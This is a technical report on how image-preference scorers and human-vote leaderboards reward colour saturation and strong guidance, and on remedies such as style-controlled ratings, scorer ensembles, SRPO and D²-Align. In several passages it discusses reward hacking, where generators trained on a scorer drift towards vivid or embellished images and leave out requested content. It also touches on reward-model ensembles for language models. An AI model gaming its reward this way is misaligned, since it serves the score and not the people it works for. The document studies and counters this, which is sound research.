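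TDG won 62% to 67% of the scorers' comparisons on the three prompt sets at the default scale, but only 47% to 50% after guidance strength was matched. The first result alone could have made TDG look like an improvement. TDG may still have benefits at matched strength. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects, numbers and colours, it scored 58.3%, compared with 57.2% for ordinary guidance at the same strength.

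### A method that reduces saturation

Adaptive projected guidance (APG) allows strong guidance without excessive colour. Part of the guidance runs parallel to the image the generator is already predicting, so adding more of it mostly multiplies the existing values, like turning up the contrast on a television. APG reduces this part and keeps the rest, which can still change the content.

APG won 20% of the Pick-a-Pic comparisons under HPSv2. Matching the guidance scales made no difference, although APG's effective scale was 15.05. The researchers conclude that HPSv2 penalises APG for removing saturation. On the same prompts, APG's win rate at the default scale was higher under the other scorers, at 38% under ImageReward, 45% under PickScore and 56% under the LAION predictor.

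HPSv2's average scores don't fit its win rates. On DrawBench, APG's average is 0.23 points higher than that of ordinary guidance at the default scale, but APG wins only 22% of comparisons. If its losses averaged 0.5 points, its wins would have to average 2.8 points for both figures to be correct. That is possible but unlikely, so the averages and win rates may come from different runs. The low win rate is more credible than the averages because it appears on all three prompt sets and with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

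A low score would also be correct if people liked APG's pictures less. Reducing saturation improves a picture only if its colours were too strong, and at the default scale of 5.5 they may not have been.

### The aesthetic predictor and newer scorers

The LAION predictor often reacted to guidance in the opposite direction. On Pick-a-Pic, its win rate for Z-Sampling rose from 65% to 76% after matching, because it gave lower scores to the pictures that ordinary guidance made at the higher scale. On DrawBench, the win rate fell from 69% to 64%. The researchers call this predictor fair because it scores the picture without the prompt, but this also means it can't measure improvements in prompt match. A weak response to guidance doesn't by itself show that a predictor agrees with people.

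HPSv3, which uses a larger and newer model than HPSv2, still showed some of the same tendency on Pick-a-Pic.

| Method | HPSv3 win rate: default | HPSv3 win rate: matched |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 79% | 67% |
| PAG | 71% | 68% |
| SAG | 66% | 56% |
| SEG | 62% | 56% |
| TDG | 59% | 49% |
| CFG++ | 55% | 54% |
| APG | 44% | 39% |
| FreeU | 39% | 35% |

Every win rate dropped by 1 to 12 points after matching, but the starting point may exaggerate the drops. Ordinary guidance averaged 6.84 under HPSv3 at a scale of 5.5 and 7.34 at 5.98, a much larger jump than such a small change should cause. If the default run was unusually poor, every method would have seemed better in the first comparison.

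UnifiedReward gave similar results for some methods. TDG, SAG and CFG++ had positive scores against ordinary guidance at the default scale but slightly negative ones after matching. Z-Sampling kept its lead, with a score of 0.38 before matching and 0.40 after.

### How much of the gain is real

Higher guidance does improve some things that people want. On the GenEval benchmark, SDXL with ordinary guidance scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and 59.6% at 14.12. Counting accuracy improved the most, from 38% to 46%. On OneIG-Bench, the score for prompt match rose from 0.564 to 0.594 as the scale went from 5.5 to 10, but the score for variety fell from 0.440 to 0.404.

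A scorer should reward images that match the prompt better, so an increase in score with stronger guidance is an error only if people disagree with it. *Guidance Matters* reports no human ratings and uses example pictures to support its claim that severely damaged images can get high scores.

The paper relies on Lin and colleagues for the claim that people like strong colours, but their experiments never raised saturation above the original, so they cannot show that people prefer over-saturated pictures. Kirstain and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since voters usually preferred SDXL pictures made at a guidance scale of 9 to ones made at 3. This result is consistent with the rise in scores up to about 9, but it is not evidence about scales of 15 or 20.

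An experiment could test the higher guidance scales by asking people to compare pictures made from the same prompts and random seeds at 5.5, 9, 15 and 20. For the astronaut, HPSv2 predicts that 59% of people would prefer the picture at 20 to the one at 10. The experiment could also include a copy of each high-guidance picture with its saturation reduced to match the low-guidance one. This would help separate the appeal of colour from that of a better match to the prompt.

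Matching guidance is a useful check even without human ratings, but it does not remove any vividness that the remainder r may add. The average scale also does not show when a method applies its guidance, and the researchers found that each method had its own pattern over the sampling steps. Two methods with the same average could therefore produce different colours if one guides more strongly near the end, when the generator determines texture and colour.

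### Leaderboards based on human votes

Several public leaderboards rank image generators by human votes. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. Artificial Analysis launched a similar leaderboard with ratings based on over 45,000 votes.

The ratings are usually Bradley-Terry scores multiplied by a constant. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena for text models, follows the common convention that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A gap of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale is then 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, and a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

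In Laeng and colleagues' experiments, people's choices between abstract paintings implied that a 15% increase in colour contrast raised the log-odds of a painting being chosen by 0.5 to 0.6. If leaderboard voters reacted the same way, a generator whose images had 15% more colour contrast would gain roughly 85 to 105 points. This is only a rough indication, because generated pictures differ from abstract paintings and voters also compare content.

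A leaderboard can estimate the advantage from its votes and remove it, using the same kind of model that could separate colour from generator quality in HPDv2:

logit P(A beats B) = b_A − b_B + g(s_A − s_B)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Here b is a generator's rating, s measures a picture's style, such as its colourfulness, and g is the advantage of one extra unit of s.

In an invented example, people vote on 1,000 pairs of pictures from generators A and B. A's pictures tend to be more colourful, but B's are slightly better otherwise (b_A − b_B = −0.1 and g = 0.5).

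| Extra colourfulness of A's picture | Votes | Logit | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 200 | −0.1 | 95 (48%) |
| 1 unit | 600 | 0.4 | 359 (60%) |
| 2 units | 200 | 0.9 | 142 (71%) |

A wins 596 of the 1,000 votes, so an ordinary leaderboard puts it about 68 points ahead. The model with a style term recovers the difference of −0.1 and puts A about 17 points behind.

The model can separate the two effects because the difference in colour varies from vote to vote. If A's picture were always one unit more colourful, a rating difference of −0.1 with a style advantage of 0.5 would fit the votes just as well as a rating difference of 0.4 with no style advantage. The same problem would arise with many generators if each had a fixed degree of colourfulness. To estimate g, a leaderboard therefore needs each generator's own pictures to vary enough in colourfulness.

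A straight line may also be the wrong shape, because viewers in laboratory experiments often liked extra saturation only up to a point. Adding a term h(s_A² − s_B²) would allow for this. If h is negative, the advantage peaks at s = −g/(2h) and then declines.

### Results from text leaderboards

Most of the experience with style terms comes from text models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the length of an answer and for its headers, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

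After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers written answers to questions about images, attributes the high rank of the open model InternVL2 largely to its response style.

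Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational. Longer answers may win partly because they contain better reasoning, in which case the analysis attributes to length an advantage that comes from the model. Guidance would cause the same problem on an image leaderboard, where controlling for colour could discount some of the votes that a generator won by following the prompt.

An adjusted rating estimates which generator would win if both pictures were equally colourful. The ordinary rating may be more useful to someone choosing a generator for its default look.

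### Attractive faces in a simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the rankings from their study of faces to simulate a leaderboard with two "teams", real photographs and generated faces. Both teams started with an Elo rating of 1500. After each match, the winner took 64 × (1 − its expected chance of winning) points from the loser, so a win between equally rated teams was worth 32 points. The researchers repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the matches in random order.

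| Contest | Average attractiveness, out of 100 | Final rating: real | Final rating: generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces, more attractive generated faces | 34.1 and 67.9 | 1438 | 1562 |
| More attractive real faces, less attractive generated faces | 63.5 and 53.7 | 1506 | 1494 |

The generated faces led by 124 points in the first contest, equivalent to winning 67% of matches, and the real faces led by about 12 points in the second. The two contests are not symmetrical, because the difference in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first.

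The style formula gives a rough way to compare them. If q is the real faces' advantage at equal attractiveness and g the advantage per point of attractiveness, the contests give two equations:

q − 33.8g = −124
q + 9.8g = 12

The solution is g ≈ 3.1 and q ≈ −19. By this estimate, attractiveness accounts for about 105 of the 124 points, and the two sources would score nearly the same if the faces were equally attractive. Two contests are just enough to solve for two unknowns, so they can't test whether the formula fits. When Mannering and colleagues ran further simulations with other differences in attractiveness, the ratings tended to rise with attractiveness, but not smoothly.

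The ranking instructions made some difference. The attractive generated faces led by 131 points when participants ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 when they ranked by fidelity. In the second comparison, the real faces won when participants ranked by aesthetic preference, but the generated faces were slightly ahead when they ranked by fidelity.

The reported standard error of 0.6 points makes each rating look more precise than it is. It covers only the random order of the matches, not the choice of the 47 participants or the particular faces. Across 10,000 simulations, it implies that a rating had a standard deviation of about 60 points (0.6 × √10,000). Because one team gains the points the other loses, the gap between them had a standard deviation of about 120 points. A single simulation of the first contest could easily have ended with the real faces ahead. Fitting all the votes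 at once, as a Bradley-Terry model does, avoids this dependence on order.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face first may have made it seem more attractive. Mannering and colleagues also stress that they chose the contests to show a vulnerability. The result does not measure how much attractiveness distorts any real leaderboard, where most prompts do not ask for a face and each generator produces both attractive and unattractive people.

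Training on preferences may make such effects more common. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 generators on LMArena's open-weight image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been trained on preferences, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

### Adjustments on image leaderboards

In February 2026, Arena introduced separate rankings on its image leaderboard for seven kinds of prompt, such as portraits, art and commercial design. It also began to exclude the roughly 15% of prompts that were unsuitable, such as requests for a text-only résumé. This raised the scores of the better generators and lowered those of the weaker ones.

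Arena also ranks generators by prompt category, using the same rating method as for its main image leaderboard, and a generator's position depends on what people ask for. Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall in January 2026 but sixth for portraits. Photorealistic and cinematic prompts made up about 43% of the total, so the tastes of people who want that look strongly influence the overall ranking. Separating the prompts does not remove the effect of colour, because a vivid portrait can still beat a muted one for its colour alone.

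The May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new terms in the text, vision, search and document ratings. They correct for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left and for the advantage a model has when it comes from the same organisation as the earlier answers in a conversation. The entry does not mention the image leaderboards. In August 2025, Arena had returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because response style affected search votes differently from votes in ordinary chat. Terms developed for one kind of text may therefore not transfer to another, let alone to images.

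It is unclear whether any image leaderboard adjusts for colour or contrast. Arena's image-to-video leaderboard has displayed a "Remove Style Control" option, but the label does not name a visual property and may come from a template shared with the text leaderboards. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards, can already include extra features of each vote when calculating ratings. To adjust for colour and contrast, Arena would need to measure the saturation and contrast of both images in every vote.

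## Ways to reduce the sensitivity

A style term corrects a leaderboard's ratings after people have voted, but it does not help developers who train a generator against a scorer. Those developers have to change the scorer, combine it with others, or use its scores differently.

### Random colour changes during training

Arena researchers Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They built a scorer from about 5 million of the leaderboard's own vote pairs, covering more than 100 generators. The scorer is a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, with one added layer that produces a Bradley-Terry score. To make it less sensitive to low-level image statistics, they randomly changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% during training, shifted its hues slightly and added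 faint pixel noise, while keeping the recorded vote the same.

Random changes make colour a less reliable clue to which picture won, so a network gains less by relying on it. But changes of 5% are probably too small to matter much. Suppose the saturation of two pictures in a pair typically differs by 20% (one standard deviation). Changing each picture independently by up to 5% adds random differences with a standard deviation of about 4%. In a simple linear model, this multiplies the weight on saturation by

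0.20² / (0.20² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.96

The scorer's response to saturation would therefore fall by only about 4%. Changes of up to 50% would reduce it by about 80%, but they would hide information the scorer needs. For example, if a prompt specifies muted colours, a scorer trained on heavily altered pictures has little chance to learn which picture matches the prompt.

Ban and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of their method to measure each part's effect, but they did not test the colour changes this way. A suitable test would be to train the scorer with and without the colour changes and then rescore edited copies of the same pictures.

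The scorer was still easy to exploit. When the researchers trained FLUX.2 [dev] on its score alone, the best version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. For another generator, Ideogram 4, the figure was 26.6%. The pictures drifted towards generic embellishment and left out requested content. Because these failures involve more than colour, the random changes may still have had some effect, but those changes and millions of votes were not enough on their own to prevent exploitation.

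### Broader training data

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues changed the training images, combining high-quality photographs with images from 16 generators of several types. They also accepted only annotators who matched the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

Broader training data can weaken the colour shortcut if it includes many good pictures with restrained colours. In the invented voting example, the more vivid picture was better made in 800 of 1,000 pairs, so colour helped predict the winner. If it were better made in only 500, colour would no longer help. Adding pictures from more generators does not guarantee this balance, because the newer generators may also produce the more vivid pictures.

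Photographs in the training data can help by giving the model examples of good pictures with natural colours. However, an aesthetic predictor chose HPSv3's photographs, and its preferences may have carried over to the model. Screening annotators for agreement with artists may also replace one group's taste with another's.

HPSv3 was trained on broader data, but it still gives low scores to deliberately unconventional photographs, which shows that a picture's look affects its scores. No published test isolates its response to saturation.

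A more targeted method comes from research on text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies superficial features that a scorer rewards, adds one of them to the losing answer in a preference pair, and retrains the scorer to keep preferring the original winner. The equivalent for images would be to increase the saturation of losing pictures. If developers edited only the losers, the scorer could learn to penalize vivid pictures. Editing winners equally often would avoid this.

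### Combining several scorers

Different scorers make different mistakes, so combining them may cancel some of those mistakes out. Yuan and colleagues used nine scorers to choose training pairs for their inpainting models. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates and did the following:

1. Rank the candidates separately under each scorer, with 1 as the best rank.
2. Average each candidate's nine ranks.
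3. Use the candidate with the lowest average as the winner and the one with the highest as the loser.

Averaging ranks instead of raw scores corrects for scorers that use different scales. In a raw average, a scorer whose values differ by hundredths would have almost no influence. But ranks do not remove a preference that the scorers share, as an invented example with four scorers shows.

| Picture | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Scorer 4 | Average of 1 and 2 | Average of all four |
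|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Muted | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Distorted | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the first two scorers, the balanced picture wins. Adding two more that share the first one's taste makes the vivid picture win.

Something similar may have happened in the inpainting experiments. Yuan and colleagues describe the ensemble's results as squarely between those of HPSv2 and PickScore. For BrushNet, however, GPT-4's colour rating was 78.5 with the ensemble, 81.3 with HPSv2 and 70.6 with PickScore, which puts the ensemble about three-quarters of the way from PickScore to HPSv2. This suggests that most of the nine scorers had preferences closer to HPSv2's than to PickScore's.

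With the default training settings, the ensemble still nearly matched the better of PickScore and HPSv2 on each model. GPT-4 rated it at 82.2 for BrushNet on BrushBench, compared with 82.7 for PickScore, and at 84.6 for FLUX.1 Fill, compared with 84.7 for HPSv2. Developers could therefore use the ensemble without knowing in advance which of the two scorers suited their generator. The main drawback is having to run nine scorers on every candidate, though training the generator takes no more compute than before.

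How much averaging can help depends on how closely the scorers' errors agree. If each of *L* scorers has errors with variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

Averaging nine scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error to about 75% of a single scorer's. An unlimited number of scorers would only reduce it to 71%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a generator trained on the average score can still exploit an error common to all the scorers. Checking where the scorers disagree does not reveal such an error, because they all make it.

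In experiments with language models, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP-H, so they may share more errors than their opposite colour preferences suggest.

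### The calibrated ensemble

In the first version of their study, Yuan and colleagues attributed the ensemble's success to weaker biases. In the later version, they found that it was still open to reward hacking and proposed a calibrated ensemble, CaEN. It starts from the share of the other *N* − 1 candidates that candidate *i* beats under one scorer:

R(i) = (number of other candidates that score below i) / (N − 1)

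The method then averages R over the scorers. Without ties, this average is the mean rank on a different scale. With 16 candidates, a rank of 1 becomes 1.0 and a rank of 4 becomes 12/15 = 0.8.

The important change is in how the generator learns from this number. DPO uses only the identity of the winner and loser, and its loss keeps falling as the generator favours the winner more strongly. CaEN instead sets a target for the strength of the preference:

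loss = [(R_winner − R_loser) − m]²

Here *m* measures how much training has shifted the generator towards the winner and away from the loser. If the winner's average R is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.2, the target for *m* is 0.6, and the loss increases if *m* goes beyond it. This should limit how far a small preference for colour can push the generator, but it still pushes the generator in the same direction.

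| Method | BrushNet, GPT-4 rating | FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-rank ensemble | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Scorers weighted by their GPT-4 results | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| CaEN | 83.7 | 88.5 |

CaEN's gain on BrushNet is smaller than the roughly 0.9-point variation that Yuan and colleagues report in GPT-4's ratings of the mean-rank version. The gain on FLUX.1 Fill is more convincing, but dropping one weak scorer or changing the weights worked at least as well there. However, the weighted version has an unfair advantage because GPT-4 supplied both the weights and the final ratings.

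Yuan and colleagues also noticed that CaEN amplified the biases its scorers shared. They compensated by giving more weight to CLIP similarity and the Perception Encoder, another model that matches images to text. The reported improvement therefore comes partly from choosing scorers with different biases, not only from calibration.

A scorer that detects a specific fault can complement a preference scorer better than a second preference scorer can. Hong and colleagues turned their instruction for detecting artifacts into an extra reward, using only about 200 example pictures. Adding it to HPS raised the trained generator's realism grade from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetics grade from 0.61 to 0.55. If the judge gave vivid pictures higher aesthetics grades, part of that drop could reflect calmer colours.

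### Subtracting the score for an unwanted description

SRPO leaves the scorer unchanged and uses it twice. Shen and colleagues score each picture with a wanted description added to the prompt, such as "realistic", and again with an unwanted one. For a scorer based on CLIP, the reward is

r = f · C₁ − f · C₂ = f · (C₁ − C₂)

where *f* is the picture's vector, and C₁ and C₂ are the text vectors for the wanted and unwanted versions of the prompt. Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels out.

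In a simplified example, each vector has three numbers, for match to the scene, colour strength and realism. Let C₁ = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and C₂ = (0.6, 0.4, −0.1).

| Picture | f | Wanted | Unwanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| More vivid | (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| More realistic | (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The score for the wanted description puts the vivid picture first. The difference gives no credit for extra colour, so the realistic picture wins.

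Colour cancels completely only if it affects both scores equally. If the unwanted description is "CG Render", which the scorer may associate with strong colours, the colour number in C₂ might be 0.6 instead of 0.4. The vivid picture's difference would then be 0.20, lower than the original's 0.26, so training would favour duller pictures. The developer's choice of words therefore builds in a colour preference, whether or not the developer intends it.

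The part of the reward for matching the scene also cancels out, so the reward does little to make the generator follow the prompt. In practice, this did little harm. SRPO lowered FLUX's score on GenEval, which tests objects, numbers and colours, from 0.678 to 0.665, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 0.585. Training with SRPO also took only 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO, which left less time for the generator to lose existing abilities.

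Shen and colleagues also suggest a version modelled on classifier-free guidance:

r = f · [(1 − k)C₂ + kC₁]

With k = 1.5, the example's weight on realism rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while colour and the match to the scene both keep their full weight. This version makes the bias relatively less important but does not remove it.

Of these remedies, SRPO has the strongest evidence from human evaluation, where annotators graded a much larger share of its pictures excellent. However, it depends on how well the reward model recognizes the added words. "Painting", the most frequent word in HPSv2's training prompts, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. For aesthetic predictors, which ignore the prompt, the researchers compared each picture's score with that of a slightly noisy copy. They report that this also reduced reward hacking, but their only evidence is example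 pictures.

### Learning a correction to the prompt

Choosing suitable words by hand is difficult, so Chen and colleagues learn a correction directly in the scorer's text vectors. Their method, D²-Align, adds a vector *b* to the prompt's vector *e* and subtracts it from a second copy. It then moves from the second result past the first:

e₊ = normalise(e + b)

e₋ = normalise(e − b)

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

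The scorer compares the picture with ẽ instead of e. Without the normalising steps, and with the researchers' setting of ω = 1.5, ẽ is e + 2b. The new score is roughly the ordinary score plus a bonus for pictures whose vectors point in the direction of b.

Training has two stages. The first keeps the generator fixed and takes 3,000 steps to find the b that gives its existing pictures the highest scores. The second keeps b fixed and trains the generator for 20 steps. It isn't obvious why raising scores in the first stage should correct a bias in the second. One possible reason is that b rewards features already common in the original generator's pictures, so replacing them with a glossy, overexposed look raises the score less. Chen and colleagues support the method with experiments rather than a proof.

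They also trained with a combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity. PVS is their measure of tonal variety.

| Training of FLUX | HPSv2.1 | PVS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO with HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| DanceGRPO with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.344 | 0.581 |
| DanceGRPO with HPSv2.1 and the learned correction | 0.319 | 0.437 | 0.641 |
| D²-Align with HPSv2.1 | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

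Adding CLIP restored a little over half of the tonal range that DanceGRPO had lost. Mixing scorers can change the direction of training, and not only the size of the rewards as Shen and colleagues argue, because two scorers with opposite responses to colour can cancel each other's effect. But the right weights depend on the scorers and the generator, and a large weight on CLIP also reduces HPSv2.1's contribution.

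The learned correction restored the whole range. The DanceGRPO comparison is the cleanest test because only the reward changed. But the generator trained with the corrected reward scored only slightly higher on HPSv2.1 than the original generator, so the correction may have worked partly by making training change the generator less. Learning b also takes extra computation, and the method requires a scorer with a separate text vector, which rules out HPSv3 in its present form.

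Twenty evaluators compared images from the full D²-Align method with those from the original FLUX and three other trained versions of it. They chose D²-Align's images as the best overall 48.2% of the time, but as the most natural and harmonious in colour only 29.0% of the time. Random choice would give 20% in each case. Most of D²-Align's advantage therefore seems to have come from detail and fit to the prompt.

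### Ignoring colour or matching people's taste

The main objection to making a scorer insensitive to colour is that colour affects people's preferences. In Laeng and colleagues' online experiment, about 62% of choices favoured a painting with 15% more colour contrast. A scorer that ignored colour would predict 50% and so underestimate this preference.

The prediction loss shows how the two kinds of error compare. The correct score gap for a 62% share is 0.49, and a scorer that doubles this gap predicts 73%.

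| Scorer's response to colour | Predicted share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.693 |
| Same as people's | 62% | 0.664 |
| Twice people's | 73% | 0.691 |

A scorer that ignores colour is about as bad as one that responds to it twice as strongly as people do. For ranking finished pictures, making an existing scorer insensitive to colour is therefore an improvement only if the scorer exaggerates the effect of colour by more than a factor of about two. No published experiment has measured how much the scorers in common use exaggerate it.

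Training a generator changes the balance. In the invented example where liking peaks at a colour strength of 1.0, a scorer that ignores colour does not push a plain generator away from 0.5, so the generator's pictures miss a possible gain of 0.5 in liking. A scorer that always rewards more colour can make the pictures lose all of the 1.5 in liking they started with. Insensitivity is the safer mistake here, although colours can still drift by accident.

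Matching the human response would avoid both mistakes. Developers could measure both responses on edited copies of the same pictures and correct the score:

corrected score = r − [h_scorer(s) − h_people(s)]

The two *h* terms are the effects of saturation *s* on the scorer and on people. If an edit adds 0.49 to a picture's score but people's choices imply a gain of 0.20, the correction subtracts 0.29.

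Correcting a reward model's scores for saturation requires new votes, including votes on clearly oversaturated pictures, because training may lead a generator to produce colours that ordinary voting data never contain. The correction curve would also have to vary with the subject. If the correction covered only saturation, training could increase contrast instead, so the developers would have to measure related properties together.

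### Letting the prompt or the user decide

Even a perfect average curve is wrong for someone who asks for a dim, colourless picture. Ban and colleagues' training method handles a similar problem by making some rewards depend on the prompt. A language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open to additions, and a penalty for unrequested content applies only to strict prompts. With this method, the win rate over the original FLUX.2 was 64.2%, compared with 60.5% when the penalty applied to every prompt. On 400 prompts, the labels matched human judgments 77.8% of the time, or 89.5% for the simpler question of whether a prompt was strict.

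The method also includes a veto on the preference score. If a detector finds a known fault in a picture, the generator loses any positive preference reward for that picture, but it earns nothing extra for avoiding the fault. The veto gave a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when the detector's verdict was added as an ordinary reward, probably because the added reward let the generator gain just by satisfying the detector.

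One detector compares the new picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt and checks whether a requested drawing or painting has become more photographic. Developers could use the same design for colour, vetoing any picture that is much more saturated than the original generator's version unless the prompt asked for vivid colours. The limit on added saturation would still have to come from human choices, because some increase may be welcome.

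The complete method raised FLUX.2's rating on Arena by 69 points, equivalent to winning about 60% of human votes against the original model. The gain comes from the whole set of rewards, so it does not show how much the prompt labels or the veto contributed individually.

Most prompts do not mention colour, which leaves the choice to a default or to the user. Shen and colleagues used SRPO's control words to train brighter and darker versions of FLUX. A developer could offer several such versions and let users choose. This would suit viewers with opposite tastes better than any single score, but each version needs its own training run, and someone still has to choose a default for new users.
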